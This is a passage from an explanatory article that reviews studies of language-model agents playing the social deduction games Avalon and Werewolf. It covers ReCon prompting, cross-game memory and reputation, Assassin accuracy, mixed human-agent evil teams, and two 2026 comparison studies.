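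Memory across games gave the loyal side another source of evidence. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote notes about one another. In one series of 50 games, the two players with the best reputations after game 20 got 46% more places on quest teams in the remaining games than the two with the worst. In a separate comparison across groups of five to ten players, the evil side won 67% of 60 games with memory and 80% of 60 without it, though that difference could be due to chance. Reputation can also mislead, and one agent warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had drawn an evil role this time.

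Ellawela's Assassins identified Merlin in 67% to 100% of their guesses, but over only 18 games. In the 60 games with memory, all at the low reasoning setting, the figures imply about 5 correct guesses out of 25, while blind guessing would have produced about 6. So Merlin seems safe from an Assassin that reasons little, but may be in danger from one that reasons more. Merlin is therefore best tested against an Assassin at the highest reasoning setting available.

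People may be harder to fool than other agents. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, had people play Avalon in three randomly assigned conditions that differed in how many of the evil players were agents. Evil teams with agents did far worse than all-human ones, and teams of one person and one agent did worst.

Evil partners cannot speak privately after the night phase, so each must infer the other's plan from public moves. A person and an agent may be bad at reading each other, which would explain why the mixed teams did worse than teams with more agents. ReCon's prompts could make this worse, because the second-order step focuses on what a speech might give away. An evil agent also needs to consider how its partner will interpret the speech.

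The thesis is a reason to be cautious about ReCon's strong record as an evil team. ReCon earned that record only against other language models, which may be easier to mislead.

### The closest tests with one model

No published study seems to have tested a current model in complete Avalon games both with and without ReCon's prompts. Two 2026 studies come close in different ways.

Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyze the same 1,000 rounds with an adapted ReCon prompt and with ReAct. ReCon was preferred overall (63.9%), but ReAct did better on an initial check, in which a judge model assessed each analysis against four criteria, such as whether its suspicions matched the evidence. ReAct's analyses passed all four more often (92.5% against 84.4%). In the 18.7% of pairs where only one analysis passed all four, it was ReAct's about 72% of the time.

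ReCon made up for this in the 79.1% of pairs where both analyses passed. The judge, instructed to favor the analysis closer to the true roles, picked ReCon's as the stronger one about 74% of the time. ReCon's analyses were apparently less careful but more often insightful. The study doesn't report how often each prompt identified the right players, which would have been a better test.

The adapted prompt differs from the original in two ways that may have helped, and agent builders could try both. It asks whether an evil player in each position would behave differently from a good one, which is useful because behavior that both would show doesn't help tell them apart. It also puts both stages into a single prompt, which avoids most of the repeated input.

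The other study, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tests something like the first-order step by itself. It used a nine-player version of Werewolf, in which three werewolves hide among the villagers. A program kept a running estimate of every player's role, based on public events and the agent's private information. Some agents received these estimates in their prompts. Others received the same prompt structure without them, much like the neutral control that the ReCon experiments lacked.

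The villagers' side won 20.5% of 200 games without the estimates and 39.0% of 200 matched games with them. The test statistic implies that about 58 of the matched games changed from a loss to a win and about 21 from a win to a loss. The villagers' witch, who can poison one player, also made fewer fatal mistakes.

Gao and colleagues do not know how the estimates produce their effect. Two findings count against the obvious explanation, that agents with better beliefs make better choices. The agents' actions matched what the estimates recommended only about 21% of the time, and when only one side received the estimates, the villagers gained more if that side was the werewolves.

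Their result also makes ReCon's win rates harder to interpret. If estimates given to the werewolves can help the villagers, a higher win rate for the loyal side does not show that its members got better at finding evil players, because the extra text may have changed how the evil side spoke or voted. An Avalon test should therefore give the prompts to each side separately, as well as to both, and check whether each agent's votes follow from the roles it has guessed.
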